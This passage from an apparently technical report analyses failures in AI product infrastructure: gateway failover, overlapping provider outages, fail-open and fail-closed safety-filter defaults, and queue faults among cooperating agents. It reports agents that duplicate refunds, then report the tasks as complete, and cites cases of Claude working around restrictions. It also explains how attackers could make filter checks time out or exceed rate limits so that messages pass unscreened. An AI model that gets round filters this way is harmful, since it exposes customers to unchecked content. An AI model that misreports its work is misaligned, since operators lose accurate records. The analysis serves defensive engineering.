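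OpenAI had a similar problem on 2 June 2026, when a configuration change overloaded shared infrastructure and a service that supports rate limiting for Codex, its coding agent, became unhealthy. OpenAI then refused valid requests with code 429, which means "too many requests". Programs normally respond to this code by slowing down and trying again later, but here their request rate had not caused the refusals. Engineers put in a temporary workaround for Codex within about 50 minutes, well before the rest of the incident ended.

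None of the three defences stops the two silent faults. In the streaming fault, a model asks for two tools at once, and its answer arrives in small pieces, each numbered to show which tool call it belongs to. LiteLLM's gateway numbered every piece 0, so the client joined the instructions for both tools into one unreadable string. The error appeared only on the next turn of the conversation and looked like a network problem. In the session fault, described earlier, failover passed parts of other people's conversations to the backup model. A circuit breaker would count all of these responses as successes.

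Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent. Five entries are too few to support that, and the loud counter fault locked customers out entirely. The number is small partly because their standards of evidence were strict. They searched the public bug reports of LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, found dozens of candidates, and kept three that they could trace to a precise mechanism, all from LiteLLM. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, a company in the same field.

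The catalogue is also inconsistent about its sources. Its abstract describes the two silent faults as first-hand discoveries, but the body gives the first-hand discoveries as the mixed conversations and the synchronised retries, and traces the merged tool calls to a public LiteLLM bug report. The body is probably right, because it gives the report's number. The catalogue also gives two different causes for the frozen gateway process, a database query during a health check in the body and a function that fetches images in the appendix. The mechanisms are all plausible, but the original report is a safer source for citing a particular bug.

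### Do rival providers fail independently?

Failover to a rival assumes that the rival is still working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are Pacific:

| Company | Errors began | Errors ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
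| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 7:43 | 8:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error |

The times and causes come from three news reports: Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's records. The large cloud companies reported no outages that morning, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

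The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. Their errors began seven minutes apart, and Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI's apology extended to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic is one such partner. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with chips owned by SpaceXAI (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), the agreements also cover a second site, Colossus II, and cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month.

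This evidence is circumstantial. If Anthropic uses the whole Colossus 1 building, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, so a fault at Colossus 1 would not explain both outages. Anthropic also rents computing power from several other companies. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates, in which the company announced that engineers had identified the cause 15 minutes after the first notice, but did not name it. SpaceXAI apologized without saying what had failed in Memphis.

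OpenAI's errors began more than an hour later. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make this a huge failover problem. OpenAI instead described a routing error, but that covers only the first period of errors. It has since marked an incident page for that day "Write-up published". The news reports from 3 and 4 September do not establish whether displaced users contributed to the second period, or whether the Memphis outage affected Claude.

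On its own, the triple overlap on 3 September is weak evidence of a shared cause, because how surprising it is depends heavily on how many partial disruptions count as failures. If each company independently had significant errors 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, all three would overlap for 0.005³ of the time, about four seconds a year. The actual overlap lasted at least 34 minutes, which is around 500 years' worth. If each had errors 2% of the time, the expected overlap would be about four minutes a year, and 34 minutes would be only eight years' worth. The seven-minute gap and the Memphis agreement are better evidence of a shared cause, but only for Claude and Grok.

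A backup at another company is still worth having, but the shop should find out where each provider's models run. A gateway that switched from Claude to Grok that morning would have helped little. OpenAI might have been a better choice even during its own outage, since the reports list ChatGPT and Codex among the affected products but not the interface other companies' programs use to call its models.

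### When the gateway itself fails

The retry rules, circuit breakers and list of backup providers are usually part of the gateway, so they stop working if it fails. At 18:18 UTC on 26 November 2026, Portkey, which sells managed gateways, reported a major outage of its AI Gateway. Six minutes later, outages.live's *Portkey* (2026) listed no cause and no workaround. An application that reached its models only through Portkey could not have used Portkey's failover to get around the outage, even if every model provider was working. Cloudflare's AI Gateway customers had been in the same position in June 2025.

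The shop can prepare for this with a second route that calls one model provider directly. This route needs its own key, a short timeout and a cap on calls. The shop also has to test it regularly, because a fault in a route that nobody uses will go unnoticed. The direct route bypasses the gateway's other functions too. In the assistant, the gateway sends each message to the input filter, so messages on the direct route would reach the model unscreened unless the shop adds that check there.

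## What do AI products do when their safety filter is unavailable?

A safety filter can stop working while the rest of the system runs normally. When this happens, some AI products fail open by default, letting content through unchecked, while others fail closed and block it. The LiteLLM gateway does either, depending on which provider's filter the operator connects to it.

### Where filters run

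The assistant checks each message before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the customer. For agents, Microsoft also offers checks on what the agent is about to send to a tool and on what the tool returns, both still in preview. Each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to a June 2026 set-up guide from Microsoft.

A gateway can avoid some of this delay by running the input check alongside the model. TrueFoundry's AI gateway does this and cancels the model call if the check finds a violation. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a similar mode for a filter from the security company Gray Swan, but there the model finishes its answer even if the filter finds a violation, so the shop pays in full for a reply that no customer sees.

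The effect of a missing verdict depends on where the filter sits:

| Position of the filter | If the product fails open | If the product fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The model gets an unscreened message | The customer gets an error and the model does no work |
| After the model | The customer gets an unchecked reply | A finished reply turns into an error |
| During a streamed reply | The rest of the reply goes out unchecked | The reply breaks off partway |
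| Before a tool | The tool runs on unchecked instructions | The tool does not run |
| After a tool | The agent reads an unchecked result | The tool has acted, but the agent never gets the result |

Suppose a shop's worker agent issues a refund and the safety check on the result times out. If the product fails closed, the agent doesn't learn that the refund went through. It may try again, and the shop pays twice unless its payment system recognises the duplicate.

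Streaming, where the customer sees the reply as the model writes it, makes output checks harder because the filter has only part of the text. By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, holds text back in chunks and releases each one after checking it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes a faster, asynchronous filter, which releases text immediately and sends a signal within about 1,000 characters of a violation, by which time the customer may have read a long paragraph of the violating text. TrueFoundry does not run output filters on streamed replies because its filters need the full text. A developer who turns on streaming there to make the chat feel quicker also turns off the output filter, even when there is no outage.

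Some checks run after the product has replied, such as Microsoft's monitoring of Azure OpenAI for patterns of abuse. An outage in one of these checks delays the discovery of violations but does not delay replies.

For the other checks, the length of the timeout matters as much as the default. LiteLLM gives Gray Swan's filter 30 seconds to answer and then lets the message through. If the shop kept these settings and the filter hung, each caller would have given up by the time its message got through, so almost nobody would get an answer even though the shop was failing open. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, which covers filters that any vendor can connect, has an example with a 5-second timeout and one retry. Each attempt gets the full timeout, so a message waits at most 5 × 2 = 10 seconds. If the filter hung, about 200 of the assistant's messages would be waiting at any moment.

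### The documented defaults

Azure OpenAI fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated in April 2026 that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". Microsoft had documented the same behaviour for its wider range of hosted models in November 2025. The June 2026 guide does not cover what happens when the filter is unavailable.

In November 2025, TrueFoundry documented a single default, under which an error in a filter did not block the request. By August 2026, customers could choose among three strategies. "Enforce" blocks a request if the filter finds a violation or fails. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the filter fails. "Audit" only logs. TrueFoundry calls the second "the safest default" because an outage at the filter's vendor won't take the product down, although unchecked content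 can get through during the outage.

LiteLLM's generic interface blocks the request when a filter is unavailable, unless the operator changes a setting. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes the same default for its connection to that filter. LiteLLM's connection to Gray Swan's filter fails open, meaning it lets the request through. An operator who has tested one filter in LiteLLM therefore can't assume that another will behave the same way.

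Databricks, a data and AI company, denies a request if any error occurs while it evaluates a policy, according to its *Service policies for AI securables*. Such errors include a timeout, a bug in the customer's own policy code or a missing field in the request. Databricks also denies the request if the policy calls an outside vendor's filter and the vendor is slow or unreachable.

Mend's *Error handling* covers a Python library of filters that developers build into their own programs. By default, the program continues when a filter fails, and the result object carries a flag that the developer's code has to check.

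The table gives the month in which each product's documentation described the behaviour:

| Product | Date | With no verdict, by default | Setting | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's built-in filter | April 2026 | Passes | None given | Success code with an error inside the response |
| TrueFoundry | August 2026 | Depends on the chosen strategy | Enforce, Enforce But Ignore On Error, or Audit | Pass or fail in the request trace |
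| LiteLLM, generic interface | December 2026 | Blocks | `unreachable_fallback` and `fail_on_error` | Error to the caller |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | December 2026 | Passes | `fail_open` | `guardrail_failed_to_respond` in the log |
| Databricks | November 2026 | Blocks | Log mode, which never blocks | Success code with a refusal inside the response |
| Mend's library | May 2026 | Passes | `raise_guardrail_errors` | `execution_failed=True` in the result |

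Some security vendors' products fail open, including Gray Swan's filter in LiteLLM and DefenseClaw, a security layer for agents described in Cisco's *Fail modes*. What happens when a company's classifiers fail can also depend on the product using them. Microsoft's built-in filter runs on Azure AI Content Safety, a service that other gateways can also call. API7's gateway blocks the request by default if that service fails or times out, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. During an outage of the service, a shop using Microsoft's built-in filter would probably answer every customer unscreened, while a shop using API7's gateway would refuse them all.

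Operators often start a new filter in a trial mode that logs violations without blocking anything, but these modes also differ between products. In Databricks' version, no policy decision can block a request. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a similar mode for the filter vendor Lakera, but it applies only to flagged messages. Errors and timeouts still follow the gateway's `fail_open` setting, which is off by default, so a Lakera outage can block every customer's requests even while the filter is on trial.

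### What counts as unavailable

Products that offer a fail-open setting also differ in which faults trigger it. LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` covers network errors, timeouts and the HTTP status codes 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean a server is down or overloaded. If the filter rejects the gateway's key, LiteLLM still blocks the request. To let requests through on every fault, an operator has to turn off a second setting, `fail_on_error`, and LiteLLM's documentation warns that this is a complete bypass.

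NeuralTrust, another filter vendor, has one setting, `fail_open`, for every kind of failure. When it is on, any reply from the filter other than the success code lets the request through, including 401 and 403 (the key is wrong or lacks permission) and 429 (too many requests). An expired key would therefore turn the filter off until somebody renewed the key. During a burst of traffic, messages above the filter's rate limit would go through unfiltered, and an attacker could exceed the limit on purpose.

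By default, a gateway using Fiddler's filter blocks a request if it can't reach Fiddler, but lets the request pass if it reaches Fiddler and a check inside the filter doesn't finish. In the second case, the gateway presumably receives a normal reply, with no indication that the check was incomplete. Cisco's product lets requests pass by default after either kind of fault. Each fault has its own setting, so an operator who wants to block requests in both cases has to change both settings.

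### The error inside a successful response

When Azure OpenAI's output filter fails to run, the API still returns the model's reply with status code 200, which means success. Programs usually use this code to check whether a web request worked. The field that records why the model stopped, `finish_reason`, also has its usual value of `stop` or `length`. The failure is reported only in an error object elsewhere in the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that doesn't check for this object can show the customer the unfiltered reply as normal. When the filter blocks a prompt, by contrast, Azure OpenAI returns code 400, which most client software treats as an error that the program must handle.

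A program that checks for a filter error may check the wrong field. According to Microsoft's April 2026 page, the error appears in `content_filter_results`, but the November 2025 page for its other models names the field `content_filter_result`, without the final s. A developer's post on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page includes a real response from January 2025 that contains both fields, with the error in the singular one and nothing in the plural one. Code that followed the April 2026 advice to check that the plural field contains no error would have accepted this response as filtered.

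The same response carried a full set of verdicts on the prompt, all of them "safe". The input check had run and the output check had not, so a program has to look at each separately. For Azure OpenAI, the code should do the following:

1. Treat code 400 with the error code `content_filter` as a blocked prompt.
2. Treat a `finish_reason` of `content_filter` as a reply that the filter cut short or removed.
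3. Look for an error object under both spellings of the results field.
4. Confirm that the field contains a verdict for every category the shop relies on, such as hate or violence.

The fourth step matters most because it checks for evidence that the filter ran. The other three check only for particular signs of trouble, and a new kind of failure might not produce any of them. The fourth step works only if the shop has turned on annotations, the setting that makes Azure return verdicts for harmless text too. Without annotations, the field can be empty even when the filter ran.

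Databricks returns the success code 200 when a policy denies a request to a model, with a short message in place of the model's reply and the details in a separate object. Coding agents resend the whole conversation each time, and making the refusal look like an ordinary turn keeps the same message from triggering the block again. But errors also count as denials, so Databricks could refuse every customer's requests during a filter outage while a dashboard of status codes showed nothing wrong.

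Operators can tell filter failures from real violations in the logs if the gateway records enough detail. API7's gateway gives a request that fails closed the result "blocked", as it does for a real violation, but adds a second label for the type of error. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* gives that label as "none" for ordinary violations. An operator who charts only the first label would see an outage as a surge in attacks.

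### Forty minutes without the input filter

Suppose the vendor's input filter is down for 40 minutes. At 20 requests a second, the assistant receives 48,000 messages, of which 0.3%, or 144, break policy. A working filter that catches 90% of violations would have stopped about 130 of them and missed 14. If the assistant fails open, all 144 reach the model. If it fails closed, it blocks them but also refuses 47,856 legitimate messages.

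That is about 370 refused customers for each violation the filter would have caught. In general, if a share p of messages break policy and the filter catches a fraction r of them, the number is

(1 − p) ÷ (p × r)

The result depends mostly on p, which few operators know precisely:

| Share that breaks policy | Violations the filter would have stopped | Legitimate messages refused if failing closed | Refusals per violation |
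|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 13 | 47,986 | About 3,700 |
| 0.3% | 130 | 47,856 | About 370 |
| 3% | 1,296 | 46,560 | About 36 |

The ratio doesn't settle which default is better, because one leaked address may do more harm than 370 apologies.

If the output filter catches half of the bad replies, about 7 reach users in a normal 40 minutes, and about 72 do when the input filter fails open. These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that the model never refuses a bad request by itself. They also assume that the output filter keeps working, but it may fail too if the shop bought both filters from the same vendor.

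How long an outage lasts matters more than any of these rates. Outages tend to be short when the assistant fails closed, because customers complain quickly if it refuses everyone. An assistant that fails open can keep running unfiltered until someone reads the logs. If the filter's key expired at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody noticed until 6 a.m. on Monday, the assistant would answer 4.3 million unscreened messages. About 13,000 of them would break policy, and the filter would have stopped about 11,700 of those.

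Most missing verdicts may come from slow checks instead of full outages. If 5% of checks time out over the same 40 minutes, 2,400 messages go unscreened and, on average, about 7 of them break policy. The number could be higher because a sender may be able to influence which checks time out. For example, if very long messages slow the filter down, an attacker can lengthen a message to make its check time out.

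Agents need more verdicts for each task. TrueFoundry's gateway checks every tool call separately, so a refund that takes three tool calls could involve eight checks: one on the customer's message, two on each call and one on the final reply. If each check independently fails to return a verdict 0.1% of the time, then 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, of refunds (one in 125) will be missing at least one verdict. The default determines whether those refunds stop halfway or continue with a step unchecked.

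The shop can repair some of the damage from failing open if it knows which messages went through unchecked. LiteLLM's generic interface, when set to let requests through on any error, logs each such request at the highest severity level, with an identifier for the call. Once the filter is back, the shop could run the stored messages through it. If the filter can handle 20 extra checks a second, the 48,000 messages would take another 40 minutes. The results would show the shop which customers' data to worry about, though it couldn't take back any replies.

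### Known cases of filters that did not run

Some public cases come from customers' questions and a vendor's release notes. The developer who posted the January 2025 response had added a banned Cantonese term to an Azure blocklist. The list blocked prompts containing the term but not replies, and according to the post's title, the filter result was "always" an error. The output check was apparently not running at all, and the developer noticed only by testing a term they knew was banned.

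In December 2025, a reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, addressed a customer's filter that worked when the customer called the model directly but not when an agent called it. The reply said that the agent path might not be enforcing the filter and that other users had reported very similar problems. It suggested calling Azure AI Content Safety separately in the meantime.

According to the upgrade advice in API7's *AISIX 1.0.0*, moving to the new version of the company's gateway can repair filter entries that the old version skipped, "so they begin enforcing". Some customers had therefore configured filters that were not checking anything.

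Azure answers a request when its filter doesn't respond, but returns an error when the request names a filter policy that doesn't exist. In an April thread on Microsoft Q&A (2026), a customer whose requests were refused with this error asked what had changed. The customer got around it by creating new filters for the model.

A routine change can also leave requests unfiltered. In API7's gateway, an operator can use a wildcard to attach a filter to all of one provider's models. If someone later adds an entry for one of those models by its exact name, requests to that model skip the filter unless someone attaches it to the new entry too. *Governing AI agents at scale with Unity Catalog*, by Nasi and Leone at Databricks, says that guardrails run on every request and fail closed. However, the company's technical documentation says that guardrails do not evaluate requests the gateway forwards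 to a provider unchanged.

None of these accounts gives the number of unscreened requests or the harm that followed. Chen and colleagues attribute 3.8% of severe Microsoft incidents to content filters, but that figure includes filters that blocked legitimate requests, so it is only a rough guide to how often filters are unavailable.

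## What happens among cooperating agents when the service that connects them fails?

If the queue between the assistant and its worker agents fails, tasks can disappear, run twice or arrive in the wrong order. An agent may also mistake a damaged message for real information, and other agents may then build on the mistake. Engineers have long had a remedy for repeated tasks, but agents can undermine it. Damaged messages are harder to handle because a language model can make sense of almost any text, including an error page.

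### Lost, repeated and reordered messages

A worker that finishes a task sends the broker an acknowledgement. Brokers usually offer two kinds of delivery, which differ in when the broker deletes the task:

- **At-most-once:** The broker deletes the task as soon as it hands it over. If the worker then crashes, the task is gone and the customer never gets the refund.
- **At-least-once:** The broker keeps the task until the acknowledgement arrives, and hands it out again if none comes. A crash doesn't lose the task, but the task may run twice.

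*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) contrasts at-least-once systems with exactly-once systems, in which each operation takes effect once even if something fails. A broker can't guarantee exactly-once operation by itself when a task changes something outside the broker, such as a bank balance, because the acknowledgement can get lost after the change. For refunds, at-least-once is usually better, since the shop can prevent duplicate refunds by other means.

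Neither kind protects a task that never reached the broker. If the queue is down when the assistant tries to hand over a refund task, the assistant has to keep its own copy and send it later.

Redelivery can also change the order of tasks. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and then decides on an exchange instead. If a worker crashes while holding the refund task, the queue may deliver the exchange first, so the customer gets both new shoes and a refund. If the assistant numbers the tasks for each purchase, a worker can detect that the refund task is older than the exchange and check before paying.

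### One refund, paid twice

Suppose the shop's queue uses at-least-once delivery and restarts at a bad moment:

1. The queue hands worker A a $60 refund for a pair of shoes.
2. Worker A calls the payment service, which sends the money.
3. The queue restarts before it has stored worker A's acknowledgement.
4. Its records show an unfinished task, so it hands the refund to worker B.
5. Worker B has no record of worker A's payment and pays another $60.

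The same thing can happen without a restart. Brokers usually give a worker a set time to acknowledge a task. If the limit is 60 seconds and the task takes 90 because the model is overloaded, the broker gives the task to worker B while worker A is still working on it.

An idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated action harmless, prevents the second payment. The assistant creates the key when it writes the task, so both workers send the same one. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first request. When the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. It has to record the key before it pays, or two requests that arrive together could both trigger a payment.

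### Why checking first is not enough

Worker B could also look for an earlier refund before paying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well such checks work in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li injected faults into the services and ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that researchers inject such faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Li's percentages therefore describe what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur.

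For the six most capable models, the results were:

| Fault | What the agent received | Episodes with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | An error | 8% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | A success message | 74% |

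The agents coped well with lost confirmations because they usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. When the action was delayed, they checked too early, found nothing and repeated it. When the network delivered a request twice, the agents received no error that would have prompted a check.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of late actions unless the delay has a known limit. A request that times out has either been lost or will take effect later, and until it takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend a late one if the delay is long enough, and the action will then happen twice.

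Waiting works if the longest delay is short and known. With the 90-second delay, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour produced exactly one action in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Using software to attach a key to every action raised the share to 94% and cut the average time to a minute and a half.

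Letting agents check whether an action took effect can do harm. When an action took effect despite a fault, agents duplicated 28–31% of the unprotected actions they could check, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. When there was no way to check, the capable models asked a human in 87% of cases.

These figures don't predict how often the shop would pay twice. Li's network repeats one agent's request, while the shop's queue gives the whole task to a second agent. Li's billing service also treats refunds as safe to repeat, a protection that a shop paying by store credit or partial refund may not have.

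### When an agent writes the request anew

When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached one in 98% of episodes with faults, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with late actions, none of the agents' 432 retries with the original key led to a duplicate. Two other attempts led to duplicates because they used a new key, which an agent might make by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

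Ordinary client code can store a request and resend it unchanged, but an agent may reword it each time, asking first for a "refund for returned shoes" and then for "money back for order 4471". Any key that depends on the wording would then change. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. This works when one agent soon repeats an identical request. The shop's two workers have different identities, so their keys would differ even if their wording matched.

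The key should instead come from facts that stay the same, such as the return number and the type of payment. An order number alone is too broad, because a customer may return two items from one order and be owed two refunds. Code outside the model should attach the key and replace any key the model generates.

In Li's tests, client libraries that retried without telling the agent cut the share of episodes with exactly one action from 72% to 50%. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the shop has to find duplicates by comparing its payments with its returns.

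### An agent may take another route

When a call fails, a conventional program responds in a fixed way, such as retrying, using a named backup or stopping, but an agent can try any other tool it has. If the refund tool times out, a worker might issue store credit instead. If the original refund then goes through, the customer gets both, and a key that only the refund tool uses will not prevent the double payment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to get what it was looking for. Those cases did not involve a broken queue, so applying them here is an inference. To guard against double payment, the shop can keep one record of what it has paid for each return and have every payment tool check it.

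Other routes can also help, as when Li's agents asked a human. A worker that can't confirm a refund needs a permitted way to hand the case over, or it may keep looking for one.

### When an error is read as fact

A program that receives only half of an order record will often stop with an error, but a language model can carry on with the half it has. Suppose a dropped connection makes the shop's order lookup return an empty list. Worker A concludes that the customer has no orders and writes "no purchase found". Worker B reads the note and refuses the refund. The assistant then tells the customer that they never bought the shoes, and none of the agents has mentioned the dropped connection in its messages.

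*AgentCheck* (2026), a test system that alters the responses agents get from their tools, compared tools that failed to run properly with tools that returned bad data. It gave five agent set-ups ten tests for each type of fault. Depending on the type, the set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. These faults were also injected, and results varied widely between set-ups. On one type of bad data, one set-up passed nine of the ten tests while two others passed one each.

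Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that mistakes grow because agents typically accept one another's output without question and use it as a premise. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks based on that figure.

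The shop can stop many damaged messages before an agent reads them by using ordinary code to check that each message is complete and has the required fields. The code should also label "the lookup found nothing" differently from "the lookup failed", and send only the first to the agent as a lookup result.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant is in daily use through WhatsApp and Discord, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 incidents that met the study's criteria. Each included a period, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which something had failed but the automated indicators showed no problem.

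| Category | Incidents | Example from the category |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | A Mac lacked a common command, so a safeguard reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | A provider's used-up quota reached Wu only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
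| Error turned into false content | 4 | An error message became a report about a crisis |
| Missed operating step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while blocked tools returned empty results |

The report about a crisis began with one malformed character in a note from the web:

1. The character cut short a request to a model, and the software that forwards such requests rejected it with an error.
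2. A logging function wrote the error text to the channel that was meant to carry the model's findings, so the text ended up in a cache of findings.
3. A second model call, which looked for themes in the cache, produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
4. The assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest.

The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and considers it the most dangerous of the five. In one of the four incidents, however, an ordinary script was responsible rather than a model. After a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and marked the job as a success.

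In one incident, an agent saved notes under a filename that the system reserved for control instructions. This made the model answer every message with a short acknowledgement code. The gateway was designed to remove that code, which left the messages empty, so the user received nothing for 13 hours even though every component worked as designed.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks caught almost none, partly because a failure they caught at once would not have counted as silent. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Checks Wu added later would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring.

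The study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Claude had also helped build the system and draft the paper. The study doesn't include failures that nobody has noticed. It is good evidence that infrastructure errors can turn into believable messages in real use, but its percentages may not apply to other systems.

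### How network shape affects the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, injected false claims into groups of agents to measure how they spread. They model the process much as epidemiologists model an infection:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, and δ is the chance that it drops the claim before the next round. The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads, and β is the chance that any one of them, if misled, passes the claim on. The fitted value of β was 0.37 for a group in which all agents read each other's messages. At that value, an agent with one misled colleague has a 37% chance of accepting the claim in a round, and an agent with three has a chance of 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

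While few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

β × ρ(A) > δ

A is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections can multiply a small error. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents rarely dropped a claim once they had accepted it.

This test can mislead for a system like the shop's. In a chain where messages travel only one way, ρ(A) is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent. The inequality then predicts no growth, although the error can still pass from one end to the other, which the full equation allows for. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic and advise against treating it as a guarantee.

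The main experiment on network shape began with a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of six agent frameworks, including some with a reviewer, every agent had accepted the notice's claim by the end. The claim moved through chains one agent at a time. In star-shaped groups, it spread abruptly once the central agent accepted it, and in groups where everyone shared messages, it spread in at most three steps.

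In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim that started with the central agent reached 100% of the group. One that started with an outer worker reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An error in a message that every agent reads is therefore likely to be much worse than the same error in one worker's notes.

The way a false claim enters the system also affects how far it spreads. When the researchers inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, few reached the final output in most settings, even without a defence. In one setting, however, they reached it in 46.7% of runs. An outdated configuration file that becomes part of an agent's instructions may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong message from another agent.

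### Blocking the claim between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a layer that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that agree and sends those that conflict back to the sender for correction. For claims that do neither, the operator can choose to check them all, check only those from influential agents, or pass them all on with a warning.

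| Defence | Runs with no false claim in the final output | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Layer that passes uncertain claims on with a warning | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Layer that checks uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Layer that checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

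These averages include false claims that the researchers had worded to be convincing. An infrastructure error is usually more like the plainly worded ones. On those, self-review kept 73–100% of outputs clean, depending on the framework, and the layer's middle setting kept 96–100% clean. So for infrastructure errors, the layer would probably improve on self-review by less than the table suggests. It may also miss an empty message, which contains no claim to check.

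Detecting a false claim did little good unless the layer also blocked or corrected it. With blocking and correction switched off, only about 3% of outputs were clean, although the agents used almost 35,000 tokens. Early correction also helped. The agents had exchanged one round of messages built on the error before a correction at the second step, compared with almost four before a correction at the sixth.

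### How often the final check fails

A final agent that checks the work could catch an error that all the other agents have accepted. The MAST study by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems working on benchmark tasks and sorted their failures into 14 types. Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures: 8.2% were missing or incomplete checks, 9.1% were incorrect checks, and 6.2% were tasks that ended too early. These percentages are shares of all the failures found rather than of tasks.

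These figures measure how agents check ordinary work. The tasks were not live services and had no injected infrastructure faults, so the figures are only indirect evidence about damaged messages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to the shop's chain, a forecast in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

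Newer models also make mistakes when they check their work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to three of them. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed attempts and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the figures were 94% and 50%. A bad check often did no harm because the answer was already right.

In experiments with *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were wrong results without an explicit error. A final check that looks only for error codes would miss them all. Pan and colleagues found that many existing checks were superficial, and that adding another check to a system improved its success by 15.6%. A useful final check on a refund would query the payment service and the order database directly, because the workers' messages may all repeat the same mistake.

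## What happens when the vendor of a layer shuts it down or sells it?

When a vendor closes a service for good, the products that call it usually react as if it were a short outage and wait for it to come back. Their owners also can't carry over the score cutoffs they chose for that service. If a shop hides every comment that scores above 0.8 on one company's filter, it needs a new cutoff for another company's filter, where 0.8 means something else. Customers can compare the two filters only while both are running, but vendors usually announce a closure months ahead, which leaves time to do so. A sale is less disruptive because the service normally continues, but customers have to guess for how long.

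### Code that waits for a dead service

Suppose the vendor of the assistant's input filter closes on 31 December and nobody at the shop has acted on the notice. From 1 January the gateway follows settings meant for outages of a few minutes.

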